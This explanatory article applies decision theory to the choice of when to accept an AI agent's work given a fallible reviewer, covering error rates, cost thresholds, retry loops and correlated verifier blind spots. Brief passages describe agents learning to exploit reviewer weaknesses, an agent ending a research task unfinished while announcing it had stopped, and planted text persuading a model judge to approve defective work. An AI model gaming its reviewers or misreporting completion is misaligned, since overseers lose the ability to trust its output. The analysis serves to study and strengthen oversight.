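# When to accept work from an AI agent whose reviewer makes mistakes

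## The review loop and the four ways it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Many systems split a job between an author, the agent that produces and revises the work, and a reviewer, the agent or automatic check that judges it before anyone relies on it. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another model, reads the reviewer's verdict and decides what happens next. Reviewers sometimes pass defective work or reject correct work, and the orchestrator usually can't independently tell whether the work is correct. It therefore needs an acceptance threshold, a rule for how much reassurance is enough to accept the work.

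### One pass through the loop

Suppose the job is a Python function that counts the digits of a whole number. The author writes a loop that removes one digit at a time and adds one to a counter. The reviewer then gets the request and the code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five language models in this role. Their fullest prompt asked for a YES or NO on whether the code meets the requirement and, after a NO, for an explanation that points to particular lines or behaviour, followed by corrected code. One of their defective examples was a digit counter whose loop ended when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model correctly answered NO and predicted wrong output, but it attributed the fault to missing logic rather than a single wrong value. The author has to work from the reviewer's objection, which can be misleading even when the verdict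 is correct.

After a YES, the orchestrator normally accepts the work. After a NO, it has several options. It can send the function back with the objections and have the revised version reviewed again. It can also discard the attempt and start afresh. The proof-writing system in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) does this with edits that fail validation. A supervisor program discards the edit and repeats the same request a limited number of times before escalating. The orchestrator can also hand the work to a person. In *Curriculum Brain* (2026), a system that builds knowledge graphs from school curricula, the orchestrator writes a report on any chapter its loop cannot resolve, and a person resubmits the chapter with comments. Finally, the orchestrator can stop without accepting anything. Accepting one piece of work need not end the whole task, and *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) treats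 these as separate decisions.

### The 2023 starting point

Early loops of this kind assumed that feedback helps. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write, criticise and rewrite its own output for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let the model write its own unit tests (short checks of a function's output), reflect in words on any failure and try again. This raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Both papers also reported cases where the loop helped little or made results worse. Self-Refine gained almost nothing in mathematics, where in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, and Reflexion lost three points on MBPP, another set of Python problems.

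Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then removed the outside evidence in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. When GPT-4 reviewed and revised its own answers to grade-school word problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the true answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Some of the earlier gains, including Reflexion's on question answering, had also depended on an orchestrator that used the true answers and so could not be wrong about when to stop.

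The "cannot" in the title no longer holds in every case. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models and found that unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Even when revision raises accuracy overall, it can spoil correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the word problems but changed 44 of its 230 initially correct answers to wrong ones.

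Different kinds of research address different parts of the problem. Theory can identify the best threshold for accepting work once we know the error rates and how bad each outcome is. Researchers can measure the error rates by testing reviewers on work of known quality. Experiments on authors and on whole review loops can test whether an author gives in to a false objection. Observing deployed systems shows which acceptance rules people use, but there is usually no record of whether the accepted work was good.

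### The verdict against the truth

The work is either correct or incorrect, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases. For example, in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, got 52 right, and then reviewed its own solutions without seeing the reference answers.

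| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is correct | 34 | 18 | 52 |
| Work is defective | 7 | 41 | 48 |

The false acceptance rate, fa, is the share of defective work that the reviewer passes (7 of 48, or 15%). The false rejection rate, fr, is the share of correct work that it rejects (18 of 52, or 35%). Discrimination, J, is 1 − fa − fr, or 0.51 here. J is 1 for a reviewer that never errs and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that tosses a coin or accepts everything.

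Two reviewers with the same J can behave very differently. Tanveer gave the same 100 solutions to gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, which rejected only one correct solution and 27 defective ones. Its fr is 2%, its fa 44% and its J 0.54, almost the same as in self-review. Some of that fa arises because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances. After one revision of the rejected solutions, accuracy rose from 52% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b and to 58% with self-review, but only the gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. The experiment is a small pilot with one author model, but it shows that J alone does not determine which reviewer is more useful.

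What the orchestrator needs at the moment of decision is neither fa nor fr. It needs the belief, b: the probability that the current work is correct, given everything seen so far. Before any review, b is the base rate p, the share of the author's work that is correct at the outset. A verdict then moves it by Bayes' rule:

b after acceptance = p(1 − fr) / [p(1 − fr) + (1 − p)fa]

b after rejection = p·fr / [p·fr + (1 − p)(1 − fa)]

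In the table, acceptance raises b from 52% to 83% and rejection lowers it to 31%. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, checked an author that is right 90% of the time, a rejected solution would still have a 78% chance of being correct. An orchestrator that treats every NO as proof of a defect would then be wrong about most rejected solutions.

These quantities are easy to confuse when reading the literature. Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a false negative. For Shinn and colleagues, a false positive is a defective function that passes its tests. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which trains a monitor to abort failing runs, a false positive is an aborted run that would have succeeded. Shinn and colleagues also report that 59% of the MBPP functions that failed their tests were correct, but this figure is a belief after rejection, not fr. The "true state" also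 needs checking, because *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication of Jin and Chen's study, found that many supposedly false rejections were of defective code.

Two further rates describe the author's revisions. The repair rate, r, is the probability that a revision corrects defective work, and the damage rate, d, is the probability that a revision makes correct work defective. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models the whole loop with these two rates and the reviewer's two error rates. In Tanveer's self-review, revision corrected 9 of the 41 rejected wrong answers and made 3 of the 18 rejected right answers wrong, so r was 22% and d was 17%.

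### Four losses

If the digit counter with the stray 12 gets a YES, the user receives a broken function. The harm from accepting defective work is the defect loss, L. A loop makes this outcome more likely than fa suggests, because each resubmission gives the reviewer another chance to accept the defect. If the self-reviewer's fa is 15% and the author never fixes the fault, the defect has about a 55% chance of being accepted within five reviews, provided the reviewer's errors are independent from one review to the next. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) suggests a worse problem, which is that an author that adapts to past verdicts can learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses, so that a reviewer with a good record on single pieces makes many false acceptances in a loop.

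A wasted round does less harm each time but happens far more often. The loss is the round cost, c, in tokens, money or time. Of the 59 rejections in Tanveer's self-review, 47 did not change whether the answer was right: 15 right answers and 9 wrong ones came back unaltered, and 23 wrong answers were replaced by different wrong ones. Review and revision together raised token use from 668 to 2,207 per problem. Waste also occurs when an agent reviews its own work. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved every intermediate version of coding agents' work and tested it afterwards. In the successful runs of their main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Some of those steps were unavoidable, since the agents could not see the tests that would have shown they were done.

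A premature stop can take two very different forms. In the first, the loop treats unfinished work as finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which a model given a multi-stage research task sketched a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and ended after about 65 seconds without writing any experiment code. The result was worthless even if everything in the sketch was correct. This is another kind of false acceptance, in which the accepted work is incomplete rather than incorrect.

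In the other form, the loop treats recoverable work as hopeless. *Drift-Bench* (2026) contrasts two runs of one task in which the first API call (a request to another program) came back empty. In one run the agent moved on to the next sub-task and succeeded. In the other it could have asked for clarification but gave up at once. If correct work was already in hand or within reach and the user gets nothing, the loss is the withholding loss, W. If the orchestrator starts afresh, the loss is the extra work of a second attempt. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, replayed recorded runs of coding agents under fixed token budgets. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting the run continue solved more tasks at lower average cost than restarting. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) notes that the chance of aborting a run that would have succeeded accumulates over successive checkpoints,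 even when each one looks safe by itself.

A stricter reviewer makes the first kind of premature stop less likely, but it can make the second kind more likely if the orchestrator gives up after a set number of rejections.

The fourth loss is damage, which occurs when the author spoils correct work to satisfy a false objection. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a man eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported one and changed the total to $37.50. Wu and colleagues show how one false rejection can waste a round and lead to a shipped defect: the reviewer rejects a valid plan, the revision breaks it, and the reviewer then accepts the broken version.

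How much a false rejection matters therefore depends on how readily the author gives in. Shinn and colleagues preferred false rejections to false acceptances because the author may recognise a faulty test and leave its code alone, whereas a false acceptance ends the loop. This argument is sound if the author holds firm. In Tanveer's pilot, the author kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections, and all three answers it changed became wrong. Other authors give in far more readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that one model damaged verified work in 60% of runs after a false accusation.

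### Forms a threshold can take

In principle, the orchestrator accepts the work once b passes a threshold, which rises as L grows relative to W. In practice, it seldom computes b and instead applies a threshold to something easier to measure.

The acceptance test may be a score or a number of passing reviews. In Self-Refine, the reviewer can be prompted to give a numerical stop score alongside its feedback. Wu and colleagues query the reviewer separately several times about each version and count the acceptances. Requiring two passes from Tanveer's self-reviewer would raise b from 83% to 96% if its errors on the same solution were independent, but only 43% of correct solutions would then get both passes. Errors on the same piece of work are often correlated, too, in which case the second pass adds less than the formula predicts.

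A threshold can instead rest on severity, so that only sufficiently serious objections block acceptance. Jin and Chen suggest prompts that separate a possible risk from a confirmed violation. Their data also show that merely ignoring complaints about style would remove few false objections, because most look serious. Of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code, 48% cited a logic error and 14% cited a requirement nobody had stated, while few cited style or performance.

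Finally, the cap on rounds can end the loop without needing a verdict. Its effect depends on what happens to the last version. In *RestoreBench* (2026), where agents try to repair failed power-grid simulations, the orchestrator may ask for one revision. If it asks for a second, the system accepts the latest attempt, even though the orchestrator has just declined to approve it. Curriculum Brain instead sends its unresolved chapters to a person.

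## Theory: accepting or rejecting a single piece of work

In the simplest version of the orchestrator's problem, which has no loop, the author delivers one piece of work, the reviewer gives one verdict, and the orchestrator must either accept the work or refuse it for good. The right choice depends on the belief b, the defect loss L and the withholding loss W.

### The break-even belief

Accepting does harm only if the work is defective, which has probability 1 − b, so the expected loss is L(1 − b). Refusing does harm only if the work is correct, so the expected loss is Wb. Accepting is better when L(1 − b) is smaller than Wb, which rearranges to

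b > L/(L + W)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a shipped defect is ten times as bad as a withheld good result, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. An orchestrator can therefore be right to refuse work that is probably correct. The rule is simpler in odds, the probability that the work is correct divided by the probability that it is defective. The orchestrator should accept the work when the odds exceed L/W, the loss from a shipped defect divided by the loss from a withheld good result. Only this ratio matters, so neither loss needs a dollar value.

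*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general form of this rule for machine learning, using a table of four costs, one for each combination of action and true state. L is the cost of accepting defective work minus the cost of refusing it, and W is the cost of refusing correct work minus the cost of accepting it. The subtraction matters because W is often an opportunity cost, and Elkan warns that people easily measure different opportunity costs from different baselines.

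Suppose a working function is worth 10 to the user, and a broken one does 30 of harm compared with having no function. Then L is 30, W is 10 and the threshold is 0.75. L should not include another 10 for the working function the user still lacks, because rejecting the broken one would not have supplied it. Including that 10 would wrongly raise the threshold to 0.80. Neither loss should include the tokens already spent on the work, since they are gone whatever the orchestrator decides.

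The losses also vary from job to job. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. So the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% sure that the payment is legitimate, but it needs to be 96% sure for a $1,000 payment. An orchestrator that applies one threshold to both a throwaway script and a change to a payroll system likewise ignores the difference in losses.

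### From a verdict to a decision

The running example is an author whose work is correct 80% of the time and a reviewer that rejects 15% of correct work and passes 20% of defective work (p = 0.80, fr = 0.15, fa = 0.20). Out of 100 pieces, the reviewer passes 68 correct and 4 defective, and rejects 12 correct and 16 defective. The belief that a piece is correct is therefore 68/72, or 0.944, after a pass and 12/28, or 0.429, after a rejection.

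The odds that the work is good start at 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by (1 − fr)/fa, which is 4.25, raising them to 17. A rejection multiplies them by fr/(1 − fa), which is 0.1875, lowering them to 0.75. The orchestrator should accept the work when the odds exceed L/W, so the reviewer's verdict changes the decision only when L/W is between 0.75 and 17. The orchestrator should accept even rejected work if L/W is below that range, and refuse even work that passed if L/W is above it.

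The expected losses for 100 pieces, in units of W, show the same thing:

| L/W | Accept everything | Follow the reviewer | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 28 | 80 |
| 10 | 200 | 52 | 80 |
| 20 | 400 | 92 | 80 |

The reviewer is most valuable when L/W is 4, because without a review the orchestrator would have no reason to prefer accepting to refusing. When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, following the reviewer reduces the loss by only 4 units out of 20. The reviewer catches 80% of the defects, but it also blocks good work, which cancels most of the benefit.

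A better author raises both ends of the range. If the author were right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would be worth following only for L/W between about 3.6 and 81. At 50%, the range would be about 0.19 to 4.25. For this reviewer, the upper end is about 23 times the lower end however accurate the author is, because that ratio depends only on fa and fr. For a reviewer with J = 0, both multipliers are 1, so the range disappears.

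Pauker and Kassirer (1980) reached this result in medicine by asking when a test is worth ordering. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* derives two thresholds on the probability of disease. Without testing, the physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat above the upper one. The test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the treatment decision. A text from the National Academies gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A physician who would treat at 0.76 anyway gains nothing from ordering the test.

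Treating a patient corresponds to accepting the work, and the patient having the disease corresponds to the work being correct. If L/W is 4 and reviews are free, the running example's reviewer is worth consulting when the author's base rate is between 48% and 96%. If each review costs a tenth of W, the range shrinks to between 55% and 93%. An orchestrator can therefore have good reason to accept a very reliable author's work, or reject a very unreliable author's, without review.

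### When the belief comes from a model

Real reviewers can fall outside the useful range. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) had four language models review 720 code patches from 360 software issues. Each issue had one patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed, so p was 0.5. A pipeline combined each reviewer's calibrated score with a second model's score. When false acceptances and false rejections were weighted equally, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches, and its loss was 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, compared with 1 for rejecting every patch. When a false acceptance was weighted ten times as heavily as a false rejection, the pipeline accepted no patches.

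If the odds that the work is good start out even, a favourable review has to multiply them by more than 10 before accepting is better than rejecting. When Kudum and colleagues reduced the second model's score to a warning or an all-clear, an all-clear multiplied the odds by only about 1.4 on their test set, and no choice of threshold can make up for evidence that weak.

It seems safer to ask the reviewer only how likely a defect is, and to leave L and W to the orchestrator. When the experiment's prompt stated the ten-to-one losses and the resulting threshold, the models' estimates of the probability of failure moved by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points, although the patch and the evidence were the same. Some of that was ordinary variation between calls, but for three of the four models the shift was larger than repeated identical prompts produced. Mistral-medium-3.5 often repeated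 the threshold as its estimate. The models' own decisions under this prompt lost between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue, which is worse than refusing every patch. When ordinary code applied the ten-to-one threshold to estimates that the same models had given under equal losses, the loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13.

That still requires calibrated estimates, meaning that about 90% of the pieces a reviewer rates 90% likely to be correct should be correct. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that calibration describes groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about a single one. They also found that a standard correction, which rescales all of a model's scores by a single factor, can fail at the extremes, where a large L/W puts the threshold.

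A change of author can make the reviewer's scores miscalibrated too. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A score of 0.60 from a reviewer calibrated on an even mix of correct and defective work becomes 0.86 for an author whose work is correct 80% of the time. The correction assumes that only the proportion of defects has changed. If the new author's defects are subtler, the corrected score will be too high.

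### Choosing a cut-off for a score

Some reviewers give a score rather than a verdict, and the orchestrator chooses the score at which work passes. A stricter cut-off lowers fa and raises fr. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of correct work accepted, 1 − fr, against the share of defective work accepted, fa, for every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the orchestrator rejects everything to the corner where it accepts everything.

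Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to find the best point on such a curve. The expected loss of an operating point is Wp·fr + L(1 − p)·fa. All points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line, whose slope is

L(1 − p) / (Wp)

The best cut-off is where the highest line of that slope touches the curve. A steep line touches it near the strict end, and a shallow line does so near the lenient end. The slope depends on the costs and the base rate only through their product, so doubling L has the same effect on the best cut-off as doubling the odds that the work is defective. A cut-off that lies below the straight line joining two others is never the best, whatever the costs and base rate.

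Suppose the reviewer in the running example gives scores, and its earlier error rates belong to the middle of three possible cut-offs. With p still at 0.80, the figures for 100 pieces of work, with losses in units of W, are:

| Cut-off | fr | fa | Accuracy | F1 for correct work | F1 for defects | Loss, L = W | Loss, L = 5W | Loss, L = 10W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.45 | 87% | 0.92 | 0.63 | 13 | 49 | 94 |
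| Middle | 0.15 | 0.20 | 84% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 16 | 32 | 52 |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 33 | 37 | 42 |

Each cut-off is best at one of the three cost ratios. The best cut-off depends just as much on the base rate. With L fixed at 5W, the middle cut-off is best for this author, the strict one for an author who is right half the time, and the lenient one for an author who is right 95% of the time. A cut-off tuned on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad examples will usually be too strict for a good author.

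The same geometry can be used to compare two reviewers that give only verdicts. In Tanveer's pilot, self-review let through 14 fewer defective solutions than gpt-oss-20b but blocked 17 more correct ones. If the orchestrator had to accept or refuse without revision, self-review would give a lower total loss when L is more than about 1.2 times W, and gpt-oss-20b would below that.

### Why accuracy and F1 cannot make the choice

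Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is highest at the lenient cut-off in the table, whatever the value of L. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy measures expected loss correctly only when both errors carry the same loss. It was nevertheless the most common measure of yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 conferences they surveyed. Accuracy can also be high without any review when one outcome is rare. If 999 of every 1,000 pieces are correct, an orchestrator that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate.

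F1 is no better for this purpose. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class of interest) and recall (the share of that class that gets flagged). In the table, F1 is highest at the lenient cut-off if correct work is the class of interest and at the middle one if defects are, and neither result depends on L or W. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. If correct work is the class of interest, an orchestrator that maximises F1 will accept some work that it believes is more likely defective than correct, as though withholding good work were the worse error. Its decision on one piece will also depend on the other pieces in the batch. If the reviewer's scores carry no information,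 it will accept everything.

Citation checking shows how far F1 can mislead. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on spotting fabricated references in a collection where more than half were fabricated. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.73 against 0.63, because it caught 91% of the fabrications and Gemini caught 48%. But it also flagged 70% of the genuine references, against Gemini's 5%. In a realistic set of submissions, where perhaps 2% of references are fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right and under 3% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek would then be the better of the two only if a missed fabrication did more than about 73 times as much harm as a false flag. That is possible if a false flag wastes a minute of someone's time, but F1 doesn't measure the relative harm of the two errors.

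Discrimination, J, has a less obvious version of the same fault. Medical statisticians call it Youden's index and often choose the cut-off that maximises it. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that maximising J assumes a cost ratio fixed by the base rate. The assumed L/W is p/(1 − p), which is 4 for the author in the running example and 19 for one who is right 95% of the time. There is no reason for a shipped defect to become almost five times as costly because the author improved.

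An orchestrator's designer may not know L/W when choosing a reviewer. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over the plausible range of L/W. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the reviewer's probabilities, averages the loss over every possible value of L/W, and Flores and colleagues provide a version restricted to a chosen range.

### What refusal sets off

Factories face the same two errors when deciding whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting a sample. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the producer's risk as the probability of rejecting a batch whose defect level is acceptable, and the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting one whose defect level is intolerably high. These risks correspond to fr and fa, except that they apply to whole batches at two chosen defect levels. For example, if an inspector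 checks 50 items and rejects the batch when more than 2 are defective, the producer's risk is about 1% at an acceptable defect level of 1%, and the consumer's risk is about 11% at an intolerable defect level of 10%.

Such a plan sets the error rates directly, typically between 1% and 20%, and leaves the costs implicit. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) makes the costs explicit for the approval of manufacturing processes and arrives at the rule above, which is to approve a process only if the probability that it falls short is at most W/(L + W).

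Factory practice also exposes the weak point of the one-shot rule, which is that W depends on what the factory does after rejecting a batch. NIST describes a common procedure in which inspectors check every remaining item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. Under the 50-item plan, with batches of 1,000, goods that arrive 4% defective leave about 2.6% defective. Goods that arrive 10% defective leave only about 1.1% defective, because the inspector rejects most of those batches and the full check then removes the defective items. Wrongly rejecting a good batch leads to 950 further inspections, so W is the cost of those inspections rather than the value of the batch.

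An orchestrator's threshold also depends on what happens after a refusal. The function in the earlier example is worth 10 if it works and does 30 of harm if it is broken. If refusal leaves the user with nothing, the threshold is 0.75, so work from an author who is right 80% of the time can be accepted without review. If a person will instead write a working function after a refusal, at a cost of 4, refusal is worth 6 whether or not the original was correct. W falls from 10 to 4, L rises from 30 to 36, and the threshold becomes 0.90. The same author's work can then no longer be accepted without review, even though the harm from a broken function is unchanged.

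In most agent systems, refusal leads instead to a fresh attempt or a revision. Either takes another round and may produce defective work, and a revision can also spoil work that was correct. The loss from refusing the current version depends on how good the next one is likely to be and whether the orchestrator will accept it. W therefore depends partly on the acceptance threshold, so the orchestrator cannot set W first and then use the formula to calculate the threshold.

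## Theory: when rejected work is thrown away and redone

Suppose the orchestrator deletes rejected work and asks the author to start again from the original request, without passing on the objection, until an attempt passes. The user always gets something in the end, so the withholding loss W disappears, and a false rejection only adds another attempt. The remaining choice is how many reviews an attempt must pass.

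### The error rate of accepted work

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the error rate of accepted work and the expected number of attempts. They assume that attempts are independent, that the reviewer has the same error rates on every piece, and that t reviews of one attempt err independently of each other. An attempt passes only if all t reviews accept it. With base rate p, an attempt is

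- correct and accepted with probability A = p(1 − fr)^t
- defective and accepted with probability B = (1 − p)fa^t
- rejected otherwise.

The share of accepted work that is defective is therefore B/(A + B), and the expected number of attempts is 1/(A + B). For the running example (p = 0.80, fr = 0.15, fa = 0.20):

| Reviews required | Accepted work that is defective | Attempts per accepted piece | Reviews per accepted piece |
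|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.71 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.03 | 6.09 |

Each review that the work passes still multiplies the odds that it is correct by 4.25, and extra reviews help only if J is above zero. Retrying doesn't change the share of accepted work that is correct. With one review per attempt, it replaces the 28 rejections per 100 tasks with 26.4 more correct pieces and 1.6 more defective ones.

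The best number of reviews depends on the defect loss L and the cost of another round. Suppose a review costs a fifth as much as an attempt. The first review is then worth requiring if L is more than about 4.6 times the cost of an attempt, the second if L is more than 17 times, and the third if L is more than 82 times. The orchestrator can also save money by running the reviews in sequence and stopping at the first rejection. When three reviews are required, this cuts the reviews per accepted piece from 6.09 to 4.68 without changing the error rate.

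A cap on attempts raises the error rate if the orchestrator keeps the last attempt when it reaches the cap. With one review per attempt, the error rate is 6.7% with a cap of three and 9.6% with a cap of two.

### Why long chains cost more per step

Agents often work in chains, where each step builds on the accepted result of the one before. If a defect at any step spoils the final result, an error of 5.6% per step ruins 44% of ten-step chains. To keep the failure rate of the whole chain below 5%, the orchestrator has to hold the error at each step below 5% divided by the number of steps, so longer chains need more reviews per attempt:

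| Steps in the chain | Reviews required | Total attempts | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 61 |
| 100 | 5 | 282 | 1,408 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3,314 | 19,885 |

A chain 100 times as long needs 163 times as many attempts and 327 times as many reviews. Attempts grow faster than the chain because of false rejections. Each added review wrongly rejects another 15% of the correct work that has survived so far, so the author has to produce more correct attempts for each one that is accepted. With a perfect reviewer, the author would need 1.25 attempts per step at any chain length.

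Zhao and colleagues show that, for a fixed failure target, total attempts grow roughly as the number of steps raised to the power 1 + x, where

x = ln[1/(1 − fr)] / ln[(1 − fr)/fa]

In the running example x is 0.11. It is zero if the reviewer never rejects correct work.

Several lenient reviews can waste less work than fewer stricter ones, because x in the formula is smaller for more lenient cut-offs. The three cut-offs compared for the one-shot decision give x = 0.07 (lenient), 0.11 (middle) and 0.21 (strict). Four lenient reviews multiply the odds of correctness by about 20 and discard 19% of correct work, while two reviews at the middle cut-off multiply the odds by 18 and discard 28%. This works only if each review is a fresh judgement, because if the reviewer gives the same piece the same score every time, four lenient reviews achieve no more than one.

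### Reviews that share a blind spot

An fa of 20% could mean that every defect has a one-in-five chance of passing each review, or that some defects always pass and the rest are easier to catch. Zhao and colleagues extend their result to the second case by giving each piece its own probability of passing. The term fa^t then becomes the average of those probabilities, each raised to the power t, and this average can fall far more slowly than fa^t as t increases.

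Suppose 5% of defects in the running example are invisible to the reviewer and the other 95% pass with probability 0.158, so that fa is still 20%. One review gives the same 5.6% error as before, but two give 2.5% instead of 1.4%, and three give 2.1% instead of 0.3%. The error then rises to 2.7% with five reviews and 6.0% with ten, which is worse than with one, because the invisible defects pass every time while each review rejects 15% of the remaining correct work. If the same 15% of correct work failed every review, the error would instead level off at about 1.4%.

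*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives such a ceiling for systems in which every check must pass. In one simulated case, a 10% blind spot limits reliability to 0.91 no matter how many checks the system runs.

Using different reviewers should help, though perhaps less than independence would suggest. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers with independent blind regions and rejected work if any of them objected. The effective blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40. Multiplying the separate rates would predict about 0.24, but the actual rate was higher because the verifiers also made occasional errors outside those regions. The four verifiers lowered the floor under the final error from 0.25 to 0.14. Sending a random 40% of items to a perfect checker lowered it only to 0.22, since the ordinary verifier could already judge most of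 those items.

Real language models also share errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The analysis mostly concerns models answering multiple-choice questions, so it is indirect evidence about reviewers.

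*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) measured judges directly. Each call went to one of eight language models at random, and the majority of the calls decided the verdict. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. J stayed at 0.42, so the eight extra calls made the verdicts essentially no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A majority vote corrects errors that few judges make but reinforces errors that most of them make. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%, so voting can help when only a minority of judges make each error.

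### Adding a model judge to a deterministic check

Many systems already have a deterministic check, such as a test suite, and could add a language model as a second reviewer. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that if work must pass both, adding the model cannot raise fa or lower fr. Any defect that passes both must have passed the deterministic check, and any correct work that the check rejects still fails. The proof assumes nothing about the model's quality, so it holds even if someone plants text in the work that persuades the model to approve it, since the tests are unaffected. If passing either one is enough, adding the model cannot lower fa or raise fr, and defective work that fails the tests can be accepted by fooling the model. The software that accompanies the paper therefore does not allow checks to be combined in that way.

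The theorem limits fa, but in a retry loop, adding a judge can still raise the share of accepted work that is defective. Suppose the running example's reviewer is a test suite, and the added judge accepts all the defective work that passes the tests but rejects half of the correct work that passes. Each attempt still has a 4% chance of producing defective work that is accepted, but the chance of producing correct work that is accepted falls from 68% to 34%. The orchestrator keeps retrying, and 10.5% of the work it accepts is defective, up from 5.6%. The judge lowers this share only if, among pieces that pass the tests, it accepts correct ones more often than defective ones.

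The guarantee is also only as strong as the deterministic check. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks, which verified that a ledger balanced, passed a ledger that the author had emptied. After repairing dozens of such faults, they ran the checks on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and none passed. When they froze the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the defects passed. They also point out that preventing the checker and the author from editing each other's files does not make their errors statistically independent.

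### Later attempts are worth less

The formulas so far give every attempt the same chance of success. But some tasks are harder than others, and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed the effect on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the reviewer and a much larger hidden set of tests as the truth, with at least 200 attempts per task from each model. The more attempts a task needed before a solution passed, the more likely that solution was to be wrong.

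They also built a simple model of this, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The author is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass all correct work and 25% of defective work. Working through the first three attempts gives:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct and accepted | Defective and accepted | Odds that accepted work is correct |
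|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |

A solution that first passes on the third attempt is more likely to be defective than correct, even though the author and the tests have not changed. If the orchestrator can give up and return nothing, W matters again. Even if computation is free, another attempt is then worthwhile only while the odds in the last column exceed L/W. The orchestrator should make two attempts if the losses are equal, one if a defect is twice as bad as returning nothing, and none if a defect is more than about five times as bad.

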